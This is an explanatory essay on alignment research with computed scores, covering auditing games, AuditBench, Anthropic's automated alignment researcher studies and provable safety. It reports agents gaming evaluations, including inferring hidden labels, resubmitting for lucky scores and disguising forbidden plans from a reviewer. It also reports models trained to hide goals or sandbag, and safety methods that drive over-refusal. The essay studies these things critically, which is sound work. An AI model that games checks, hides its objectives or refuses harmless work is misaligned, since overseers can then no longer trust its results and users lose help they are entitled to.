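In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and trained the model not to reveal it. The model exploited known biases in reward models, the programs that predict which answers human raters will prefer. Three of four human auditing teams found the objective. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. But the training data was unusually revealing. Marks later noted that some documents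 more or less stated what was wrong with the model, so an auditor who found one had most of the answer.

Human auditors can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that found the same model's hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It often fixed on an early hypothesis and stopped looking for others. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Another agent held hundreds of conversations with models with planted behaviours and uncovered seven of the ten behaviours, although a person then had to read the many transcripts it had marked as possibly worrying.

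Testing with one planted fault gives little evidence about auditing in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 behaviours. One model flatters every user, another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. Each behaviour has four versions, which combine two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. When it could only chat with the model, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. With the most useful tool, which has another model write varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text, it succeeded in 58.0%.

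In AuditBench, the agent submits ten guesses, and a language model decides whether any of them describes the planted behaviour. The agent isn't penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right, though a developer would have to investigate all ten. The scoring can also produce false rejections, because a guess counts as wrong if it describes a real fault that the audited model already had before the researchers trained it. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that these existing faults complicate the rules for winning.

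Games that include harmless models measure false alarms directly. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors tried to pick out models that deliberately underperformed on tests from among harmless decoys. The auditors classified one of five models correctly, then two of five with more access, while coin tosses would have averaged 2.5. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result on an easier problem, in which the saboteurs had not been trained to hide. A person working with an auditing agent correctly identified three saboteurs and two harmless models, but the agent's own summary exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

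All these games assume that a method which finds planted faults will also find faults that arise by accident. AuditBench gives reason for caution, because success depended heavily on how the fault was planted. Researchers trained half the models on 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour, and the other half on conversations in which an assistant displayed it. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of attempts with the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and on 22.2% with the hardest, which had learned from conversations. The best tool overall, which prompts a model to continue plain text, reached 86.6% on the easiest group, whose models had learned their behaviour from plain text. On the hardest group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. A fault that arises by accident might resemble those in either group or neither.

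### Scoring a behaviour

Researchers can also specify a behaviour and measure how often a model shows it, instead of planting a fault. Sometimes a simple program is enough to do this. For example, AuditBench includes models that invent citations, which a program can catch by looking up each citation. It also includes models that cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that handles only the test cases, which a program can catch by running the code on new tests. Developers can use the same measurement as a benchmark to compare models or as a reward to train them.

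Other behaviours are harder to reduce to a rule. Consider a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, and suppose someone asks it for help with a crime. It might refuse in its answer but give harmful details in its reasoning. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, split safe behaviour on such requests into four rewards. One score is for reasoning that explicitly considers whether the request is harmful, and another is for keeping malicious content out of both the reasoning and the answer. The model also earns reward when its reasoning and answer agree, and when it offers constructive advice as well as a refusal. The total is

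R = R_reasoning + α₁R_harmless + α₂R_consistent + α₃R_useful

where the three α's set how much the last three scores count relative to the first.

Sun and colleagues call these rewards verifiable, but a language model assigns all four. Another model writes guidance for each request beforehand, such as a list of harmful details to watch for, to make the marks more accurate. The same training run also includes mathematics and coding problems that a program checks. Calling all of these rewards verifiable obscures the difference between a program's check and a language model's judgement, which may be wrong in the same way every time.

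Splitting the score into four marks helps because, with a single mark for the whole response, a safe answer could make up for dangerous reasoning. Sun and colleagues argue that such single marks encourage reward hacking. They report safer behaviour and fewer needless refusals than with earlier methods, on models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. But separate marks won't reveal a kind of harm that the grader fails to recognise.

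Safety training can also damage a model's other abilities, so Sun and colleagues measure the loss as a fall in reward on reasoning tasks. Let g_s be the change to the model's parameters that would most improve the safety reward, and g_r the change that would most improve the reasoning reward. If the two conflict, which means that their inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative, the method replaces g_s with

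g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

For example, if a model has two parameters, with g_s = (3, −1) and g_r = (0, 2), the inner product is −2 and ‖g_r‖² is 4, so the corrected change is (3, −1) + 0.5 × (0, 2) = (3, 0). This change keeps the part of the safety update that does not conflict with reasoning. For small enough steps, the correction prevents the safety update from lowering the reasoning reward, but it does not protect abilities that the reasoning tasks do not measure.

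Whether the score comes from a rule or a grader, this conversion assumes that the chosen behaviour represents the property people care about, and that the model behaves the same way outside the test. Planting faults in models can help check part of this. Anthropic built an agent that writes a benchmark for any behaviour a researcher names, then ran the benchmarks on models with and without that behaviour. The scores separated the two kinds of model in 88% of runs, and most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

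### Predicting a result

The recorded result of a completed experiment can serve as an answer key. Researchers can describe the set-up to an AI system, ask it to predict the outcome, and compare its prediction with the result. For example, they could use AuditBench to ask whether tools that read a model's internal activity help an agent audit the hardest group of models. The tools lowered the agent's success rate by 3.8 percentage points on average, though a sensible person might have expected them to help.

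A program can score predictions given as probabilities. With the Brier score, a prediction of probability p receives a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. Someone who gives a new method a 70% chance of beating the old one receives 0.09 if it does and 0.49 if it doesn't. If the true chance is q, the average penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

This is smallest when p equals q, so a forecaster does best by stating the probability they believe. Even a low penalty has to be compared with a baseline. If 80% of the experiments in a collection succeeded, a forecaster who knows only that rate and always answers 80% will get an average penalty of 0.16. A system needs a lower average to show it can tell promising experiments from poor ones.

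The results must also be new to the system. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research completed after a model's training data ends, which would deal with this. Asking the question before anyone runs the experiment would too. New experiments keep supplying new questions, unlike a fixed set of planted faults.

Testing a system on how well it predicts experimental results assumes that a good predictor understands the subject well enough to do useful research. This may be partly true, since a researcher who can foresee failures wastes less time. But people chose the experiments, and the score doesn't measure whether the system would have thought of them or could interpret a surprising result. Any errors in the published results also carry over into the answer key.

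### A progress metric for auditing

Marks wants to go further and use a computed score to guide a whole field. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, he compares alignment with other areas of machine learning. People who design model architectures can easily tell whether they have reduced errors in predicting text, and engineers can easily tell whether they have made models run faster. Alignment researchers mostly have no easy way to tell whether their work is succeeding, and Marks thinks this makes it hard to recruit people and to decide which approaches deserve more effort. The field also relies on the opinions of a few prominent researchers as a result. Marks proposes that auditing researchers build tools that increase the success rate of AI auditing agents on a standard set of test models.

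One of Marks's examples is model diffing, which looks for differences between two versions of a model. Researchers usually test a diffing method by checking whether the differences it reports seem real. Marks would instead give the method to an auditing agent as a tool and measure whether it helps the agent discover more often, for example, that a model trained on insecure code has started to misbehave in other ways. Researchers could then compare very different tools on the same problem.

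Marks attaches several conditions, which the field has only partly met. The test models must be varied and must resemble the misaligned models that might really arise. When he wrote, the only good model for open-ended audits was the one from the 2025 game, which he estimates took eight to twelve months of full-time work. When Anthropic later introduced AuditBench, it described the lack of a standard testbed as a bottleneck. AuditBench supplies many more models, along with shared software for testing tools on them. Marks also wants the tests to change as AI systems do.

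Some tests also need to use faults nobody planted. Marks suggests auditing models whose faults were discovered after release, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users. This would test auditors on natural faults, but only on ones people had already found. An agent trained on later news might also already know about them.

A critic whom other commenters call Richard objects that great advances bring new concepts, which nobody can score in advance. He argues that if physicists after Galileo had agreed on a number to increase, they would have missed most later progress because they couldn't have known which number mattered. He wants young researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else does. He thinks "bad metrics are worse than no metrics" because a poor proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what they care about, would lead these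 researchers astray.

Marks agrees with that last claim. He replies that he is proposing one particular metric after working on auditing for a long time, and that critics should explain what is wrong with it. He also thinks Richard's argument would apply equally to any concrete problem chosen in advance, even one without a numerical metric. And solving a problem nobody else could solve is a good way to show that an insight is real, as physicists did with the atomic bomb in 1945.

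Marks's reply answers the general objection, but AuditBench has since provided a specific one. A researcher who wanted the highest average would favour the plain-text tool, but much of that tool's lead comes from the models trained on documents. The average therefore depends on how many models of each kind the benchmark includes, and nobody knows which kind future misaligned models will resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues report each group separately, which shows where a tool works and where it fails, but not which group matters most.

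Another commenter doubts that small improvements matter. He expects a tool to either make a fault obvious or be almost useless, so he would put most effort into building test models on which every existing method fails. Some AuditBench results fit this expectation. In one group of models, chat alone exposed a bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts, and the plain-text tool exposed it in 15. Marks agrees that good test models are the hardest and most important part, but he still wants auditing agents because they let a single researcher repeat the game throughout a project.

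One commenter would hesitate to call a new model aligned because it had passed an audit, even if the audit had found every planted fault. The commenter's concern is that a capable model might exploit whatever the auditors' methods overlook.

### Protecting the answers

A score stops being informative if whoever is trying to raise it can see the answers, and even a small leak can matter. In one comparison, Burns and colleagues used the correct answers only to decide when to stop training the student. The student never trained on those answers, but on language tasks its PGR was 15 percentage points higher than when it trained to the end. Burns and colleagues call this cheating and do not count it as a valid method. They checked their own methods against the correct answers many times during development, but kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks aside until later.

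Auditing researchers need the same separation between development and testing. For its 2025 auditing agents, Anthropic had only one model with a hidden objective, so it used that model both to improve the agent and to measure its performance, and warned that the results might be unrepresentative. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of their 56 models for developing tools. Marks points out that a researcher who knows the answer can also give most of it away through a hint in the agent's instructions, because an auditor that suspects the right fault can usually confirm it easily.

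An AI agent doing the research may look for the answers in the validation data. Some researchers propose keeping that data on a system the agent cannot reach, and adding opportunities to cheat to see whether it takes them. Limiting how often the agent can submit work would also help, because every score it receives reveals a little about the hidden data. These safeguards make it more likely that a high score reflects success on the substitute problem. The table lists what each score would still not measure.

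| Alignment task | Available conversion | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising a model more capable than its supervisors | Train it on a weaker model's labels and compute the PGR | Whether human mistakes have the same effect as a small model's; abilities that human text does not demonstrate |
| Finding a hidden goal | Plant a goal and count how often auditors identify it | Goals that arise by accident, or that nobody thought to plant |
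| Telling saboteurs from harmless models | Mix planted saboteurs with decoys and count correct classifications | Saboteurs that hide better than the planted ones |
| Comparing auditing tools | Measure the change in an agent's success rate | How much a tool would help a person; results on models trained in other ways |
| Training a model to handle harmful requests | Reward specified features of its reasoning and answers | Harms the grader misses; behaviour on requests unlike those in training |
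| Testing a behavioural benchmark | Try it on models with and without the planted behaviour | Whether the behaviour is the one people should worry about |
| Judging ideas for experiments | Score predictions against the results | Whether an experiment is worth running, and what its result means |

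## What have AI agents achieved on alignment problems with a computed score?

In 2026 Anthropic published two studies of AI agents working on alignment problems that a program could score. In the April study, agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weak model's labels. In the August study, agents looked for ways to train common faults such as flattery and deception out of small models. Anthropic calls the agents in both studies automated alignment researchers because each one comes up with an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment and decides what to try next.

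### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem that Burns and colleagues had studied at OpenAI. The weak teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. Each agent's score, called PGR, was the share of the performance gap between the teacher and a fully supervised student that its method closed.

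The agents worked mainly on a chat task, in which a model picks the better of two replies. The training examples and one test set came from the public datasets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. A second test set came from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, to show whether a method worked on unfamiliar comparisons. Wen and colleagues kept two other tasks for later, judging whether a mathematics answer was right and judging whether a program was correct.

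The agents had no access to the correct labels. They could send predictions to a remote server as often as they liked, and it returned a PGR each time. They also shared findings on a forum and reused one another's code.

Before the agents started, two of the study's researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days and 800 hours of combined work. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

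The agents clearly improved on the published methods, but the comparison with the two authors favors the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' 800. The authors were also tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. We don't know what the authors would have found with the same time and freedom.

Some of the agents' methods are simple. One of them, which achieved a PGR of 0.68, first trains the student on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident. It then trains on all the examples in smaller steps, so that the less reliable labels undo less of what the student has learned.

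A more elaborate method, with a PGR of 0.93, partly relies on a check that needs no correct answers. It shows the student each pair of replies in both orders. Let p be the probability the student gives to reply A being better when A comes first, and p′ the probability it gives to reply B when B comes first. A consistent student's two probabilities add up to 1. The method scores the student by

(1 − |p − (1 − p′)|) × |2p − 1|

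The first factor rewards consistency and the second rewards confidence. If p is 0.9 and p′ is 0.2, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A student that favours whichever reply comes first might have 0.9 for both and score 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The method makes small random changes to the student's parameters and moves the parameters in the directions that raise this score. A student can be consistently wrong, so the method starts by training it on the teacher's labels, giving more weight to those that agree with the student's internal representations.

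Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as trying to reweight the data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that agents without suggestions reached almost three times the human score, well short of 0.97. A fixed workflow also made the agents less successful, because it stopped them from running small experiments before large ones.

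### Trying the methods elsewhere

The student never trained on the test data, but the agents submitted so many attempts to the same test that they could choose their methods by the results. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend judging such methods on entirely new datasets. They applied two of the agents' best methods from the chat task to mathematics and code, changing only the settings.

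The best method worked on both mathematics and code, with PGRs of 0.94 and 0.47. Anthropic says the code score is twice the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code.

Wen and colleagues also used Anthropic's production training system to test a method on Claude Sonnet 4. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong and corrects the labels accordingly. It raised the score on held-out data by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect they drew out the base model's preferences poorly, since they only asked it to choose A or B in a single token.

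Wen and colleagues report that the method used in the production trial had a PGR of 0.78, below at least two others, although Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe it as the agents' most effective method. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the 0.97 method would work on a large model. Nobody has yet shown that the agents' ideas succeed at that scale, though one trial of one method can't establish that they fail.

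### Shortcuts nobody predicted

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, the most common answer to a question was usually right, so an agent could pick that answer and ignore the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also figured out which programs came from the same AI model and how often each model's programs were correct. Some trained the same model repeatedly with different random starting points and kept the luckiest result. Others inferred hidden labels from how the score changed between submissions.

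Although running a program is normally a sensible way to find out whether it works, it counted as cheating here because the agents were supposed to rely on the weak teacher. The teacher stood in for people who can't check a model's work, and the PGR didn't measure whether the agents had relied on it.

None of the authors predicted these shortcuts, even though they had worked to remove exploitable patterns from the data, for example by balancing correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty. When the authors patched the environment, the agents found new shortcuts. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

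The second test sets didn't expose the shortcuts in mathematics and code either, because the same patterns held in those sets. The agents therefore did their main work on the chat task, which was harder to exploit. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries produced by cheating. But the researchers didn't predict any of the shortcuts, which is a reason to doubt that they would recognise every one afterwards.

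### Ten faults and a stricter score

The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), blocked several of these routes. Its agents had to submit a trained model instead of a list of predictions, and a separate program tested the model on examples the agents never saw.

The study covered ten alignment failures, each in an open model with between 2 and 7 billion parameters. For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

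1. An agent reads the survey and a shared leaderboard, chooses a method, and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results.
2. Another copy of Opus 4.8 reads the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy answers from a more capable model.
3. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
4. The evaluator scores the trained model and posts the result.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve on. On each benchmark, the evaluator computed how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had closed:

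closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

One hallucination benchmark, for example, tests whether a model sticks to what a document says. The untrained model scored 0.577, so a method that raised this to 0.79 would close half the gap to 1.0.

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 of the gap on three benchmarks, its score is the cube root of 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2, or about 0.33. If it closes none of the gap on the third, its score is 0, although the ordinary average would still be 0.3. An agent therefore had to close some of the gap on every benchmark, not just the easiest.

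The agents made progress on all ten failures. These are the best results that Chen and colleagues report, in order of the share of the gap closed:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows an instruction hidden in data or in a tool's output | 79% |
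| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
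| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user | 26% |

The agents mostly refined known techniques. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on earlier research. On deception, the best agent method and the best human idea both centered on training the model to give the answer it would have given without pressure. The agent's version used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a statement planted in them was true. The model had to correct the false statement and accept the true one, so it couldn't succeed by contradicting everything.

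Using several benchmarks mattered a lot. When Chen and colleagues scored one team on a single prompt-injection benchmark, the team's winning method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two prompt-injection benchmarks the team hadn't worked on, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

They repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams, each working on a different benchmark. Every team improved its own score, but on the other tests the average change was within 0.03 of zero. On two of the benchmarks, the highest-scoring methods tended to make the model refuse harmless requests too. One method left the model answering only 6% of harmless requests, when the minimum allowed was 58%.

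### Do the gains last outside the benchmarks?

Each failure also had a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this benchmark. Some of these tests were harder than others. The one for prompt injection switched from ordinary text to an agent using tools, while the one for power seeking used new games from the same collection of text adventures that the agents were already working on.

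The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the originals. This is evidence that they aren't tied to one model, but weaker evidence that they would work on a frontier system, because the largest model had only 14 billion parameters.

Chen and colleagues then used Petri, an open-source auditing tool. In Petri, an auditor model invents a situation meant to provoke a particular failure and holds a conversation with the model under test. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores the worst behaviour in it from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most harmful. For jailbreaks, a clear refusal scores 1 and concrete help with the harmful request scores 8 or more. Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and judge, and ran conversations of one, three and five turns. The trained models did better than the originals for almost every combination of failure and conversation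 length.

The size of the improvement varied. In three-turn audits for prompt injection, the average score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86% of the way to a perfect 1 and close to the 79% of the gap closed on the benchmarks. For deception, the same method closed 82% of the benchmark gap, but the audit score fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7, or 28% of the way to 1. The 82% would therefore be a badly misleading measure of how honest the model had become.

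Near the top of the leaderboard, a higher benchmark score also stopped predicting a better audit result. On deception, a mid-ranked method scored 5.4 in the audit, slightly better than the winner, though the difference was within the margin of error. On prompt injection, a mid-ranked method improved by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures and treat the pattern as an open question. If it holds, much of the agents' later work improved benchmark scores without making the models behave better.

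One weakness of the audit is that the agents, the code reviewer, the auditor and the judge were all Claude models. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems with shared weights, data and training may make more correlated errors than people do, so a fault that one Claude model overlooks may escape the others too. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of misaligned AI, published a more general analysis of alignment assessments, whose writer was unsure whether current techniques alone would reliably catch a misaligned frontier model in about a year's time. Petri provides good evidence about faults that show up in conversation when an auditor tries to provoke them, but much less about a model that can recognise an audit and behave well until it is over.

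### What the training cost

Safety training can make a model less useful, so Chen and colleagues tested every method on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. They rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. The mathematics and instruction tests have only 200 questions, so their intervals are wide.

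If the original model follows the instructions in 150 of 200 prompts, or 75%, its interval runs from about 69% to 81%. If the trained model scores 63%, its interval runs from about 56% to 70%. The two intervals overlap slightly, so the method passes despite a drop of 12 points. At 62%, the upper end of the trained model's interval falls just below 69% and the method fails. Chen and colleagues say that a drop generally has to exceed about 11 to 13 points for the check to detect it.

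Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, including drops of 9.5 to 12 points for those targeting prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination. None of these drops was large enough to fail the check. But if training had no real effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all ten falling would be about one in a thousand. The training very probably reduced the models' ability to follow instructions, even though no single result proves it. Mathematics scores also fell by 10 points for the method targeting reward hacking, which had the highest safety score.

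Anthropic nevertheless announced that the agents had improved benchmark scores "without degrading capabilities". The check can't support that claim, and the detailed results count against it. A later version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), says only that the methods "largely" preserve general capability, and its title no longer includes the word "reliably".

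In larger experiments, one team of twelve agents spent a week improving a 32-billion-parameter model, and another team of twelve did the same with a 72-billion-parameter model. Each team worked on ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once, and its score came directly from Petri. Audit scores improved on all ten for both models, with the average falling from 6.20 to 4.92 for the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the larger. Because the agents were now working to improve the Petri score itself, it no longer provided an independent test.

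This time Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model refuse more harmless requests. On the smaller model, the best accepted method scored 21.6 out of 100. A rejected method scored 48.0 and did better on nine of the ten behaviours. Excessive refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections. Without this rule, the agents would have produced a model that looked much safer but refused more harmless requests.

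### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each had published on at least one of the ten failures and spent up to eight hours proposing a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and Chen's team implemented and scored each one. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, scoring 67% versus 10% on jailbreaks and 26% versus 12% on sycophancy.

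The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to outscore the best human idea. This average includes three failures for which no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. On one of those three, reward hacking, the agents took the lead immediately. The average for the remaining four failures was 8.6 hours.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could revise their ideas after seeing a score and the researchers couldn't. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how good the chosen method is. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high on average. Noise can't explain the 57-point lead on jailbreaks, but it could explain much of the 14-point lead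 on sycophancy.

Anthropic's chart for deception overstates the agents' advantage over human researchers. It shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and the humans closing 20%, but the agents' figure averages the best method from each of several runs, while the humans' figure averages all their ideas. Anthropic says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one.

The results show that agents can search through methods far more cheaply than people. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the GPUs, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. To find out whether agents or people are better at research, Chen and colleagues would have to let people test and revise their ideas for as long as the agents did.

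Chen and colleagues also gave human ideas to new teams of agents as starting points. Thirty runs that began this way did about as well as thirty that didn't. From this, they suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But the experiment suggests only that one more human idea at the start adds little, because both groups of agents read the same published research, most of it by humans, and people had chosen the failures, the benchmarks and the rules.

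### Training a frontier model

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version had received some alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic gives a model before release. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not change the training method. The score came from Petri and covered all ten failures together. Chen and colleagues rejected any solution that made one failure significantly worse, increased refusals of harmless requests, or made the model more likely to notice that it was being tested.

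In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best one closed 65% of the safety gap with about 2,400 training examples built from simple templates and public datasets. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

Chen and colleagues see this as an early test of whether a model can align a stronger successor, and the result is impressive for so little data. But Sonnet 5 was trying directly to raise the Petri score, and 65% was its best attempt. Anthropic's production training has to prepare a model for everything its users will do, including situations this audit doesn't cover. Scores of 65% and 72% therefore don't mean the two models are almost equally safe. Chen and colleagues say the result doesn't directly apply to overall alignment, and they haven't tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

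The same caution applies to Anthropic's claim that the winning solution was about 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. The solution may have reached a similar score on ten failures with that much less data, but the production data had to do more than fix those failures, and the early version had already received training that the small dataset built on.

### Cheating in the second study

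After the main runs, AI monitors read the agents' records, including their written reasoning, and Opus 4.8 reviewed every suspicious case. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight they tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Some attempts fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three of its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

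The study's design probably explains part of the low rate, since agents that never see test questions have fewer ways to exploit them. The 2.4% also includes only the cheating that the monitors caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that they caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a model more determined to get a high score might tamper with the evaluation or select its results more carefully. The rate could therefore be different for a later model or under different rules.

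### Is evaluation the new bottleneck?

Wen and colleagues conclude that designing evaluations, rather than having and testing ideas, is becoming the main bottleneck in alignment research. They want researchers to find measures on which agents can improve without merely exploiting quirks of a particular test. Anthropic similarly argues that agents may need less research taste, the ability to sense which ideas are promising, if they can test hundreds of ideas cheaply.

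On the problems these two studies chose, the agents produced methods faster than people could examine them, and whether those methods were useful depended largely on the quality of the evaluation. The jailbreak teams worked equally diligently on three benchmarks, but almost none of their work carried over to other tests. Chen and colleagues say it is hard to predict which benchmark will produce a general improvement. People also had to inspect every benchmark before the agents could use it, reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each.

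The studies provide less support for the claim about alignment research as a whole, because both teams picked problems that already had a usable score. Anthropic calls weak-to-strong supervision "unusually well-suited to automation" and says the result doesn't mean that frontier models are general-purpose alignment scientists. The studies can't show that ideas have stopped being scarce for problems where nobody knows how to score progress. Finding the right evaluation for those problems may require a new idea about what to measure.

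Wen and colleagues hope the April work could help with those problems too. If agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many tasks and on large models, developers could use it to train AI systems on research that no program can score. But the only production trial so far produced no measurable benefit.

Chen and colleagues chose their problems partly because Bowkis and colleagues had warned about automating work that people can't judge reliably. The first version of the Chen study says that an "objective benchmark, not a fallible human", decides whether a fix works. The revised version refers instead to evaluations specified in advance. This is more accurate, because language models grade some of the benchmarks and fallible people selected all of them.

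Agents have no score to improve when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict which failures will appear in the next generation of AI systems. They also suggest a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. Researchers would still have to decide whether that test measured the failure they were worried about.

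## How much of AI safety can be stated and proved as a theorem?

The benchmarks and audits in Anthropic's two studies could only sample a model's behaviour. A mathematical proof can cover every case, and some researchers want developers of powerful AI to supply such a proof before deployment. People have proved strong results about some of the ordinary software that surrounds AI models, and narrower results about neural networks. Nobody is known to have proved that a large model will behave safely in the world.

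### A guarantee in three parts

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for proof. They argue that AI systems that could do as much damage as an aircraft or a nuclear power plant should meet safety standards at least as strict. They doubt that testing alone can show that a system meets such standards. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, they say, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. Even this overstates what the test shows, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would pass 37% of the time. The result also stops applying when conditions change, for example if other drivers learn to push in front of self-driving cars. And a model that can recognise a test may behave well only during tests.

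Their alternative has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a proven upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose a neural network drives a shuttle bus, and the operator wants a guarantee that the bus never hits anything while it is moving. The world model has to supply facts about the bus and its surroundings. The speed v is at most 10 metres per second, the sensors detect every obstacle within d = 15 metres, the brakes engage within τ = 0.2 seconds and then slow the bus by at least a = 5 metres per second every second, and obstacles stay still. The specification is that the distance to the nearest obstacle stays above zero whenever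 the bus is moving. The verifier then has to prove that the bus can always stop in time:

vτ + v²/(2a) < d

A separate, simple program brakes whenever an obstacle comes within 15 metres, whatever the neural network outputs. The bus travels at most 2 metres before the brakes engage and 10 metres afterwards, so it stops within 12 metres. The proof doesn't depend on how the network behaves. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise want self-driving cars to have a backup system that takes over when a monitor finds that the world model's assumptions no longer hold.

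If rain halves the braking force, the bus needs 22 metres to stop. The proof is still correct, but the bus hits the obstacle.

People are harder to model than brakes, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a set of things a person might do and proving that the system is safe for all of them. If a pedestrian might walk towards the bus at 2 metres per second, the bus has to slow down to about 9.4 metres per second for the proof to hold. If someone might step out from behind a parked van one metre ahead, the bus can't go faster than about 2.3 metres per second, roughly a jogging pace. A world model that allows for more possible behaviour makes the guarantee more reliable but can leave the system too restricted to be useful.

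Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose each step lasts a second and ε is one in a million. The guaranteed probability of staying safe is then 99.6% for an hour of driving but only about 3% for a thousand hours. The real risk may be much lower than this implies, but the proof no longer establishes that. One proposal is therefore to approve a system for a limited period, after which it has to pass verification again or shut down safely.

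### Systems designed for proof

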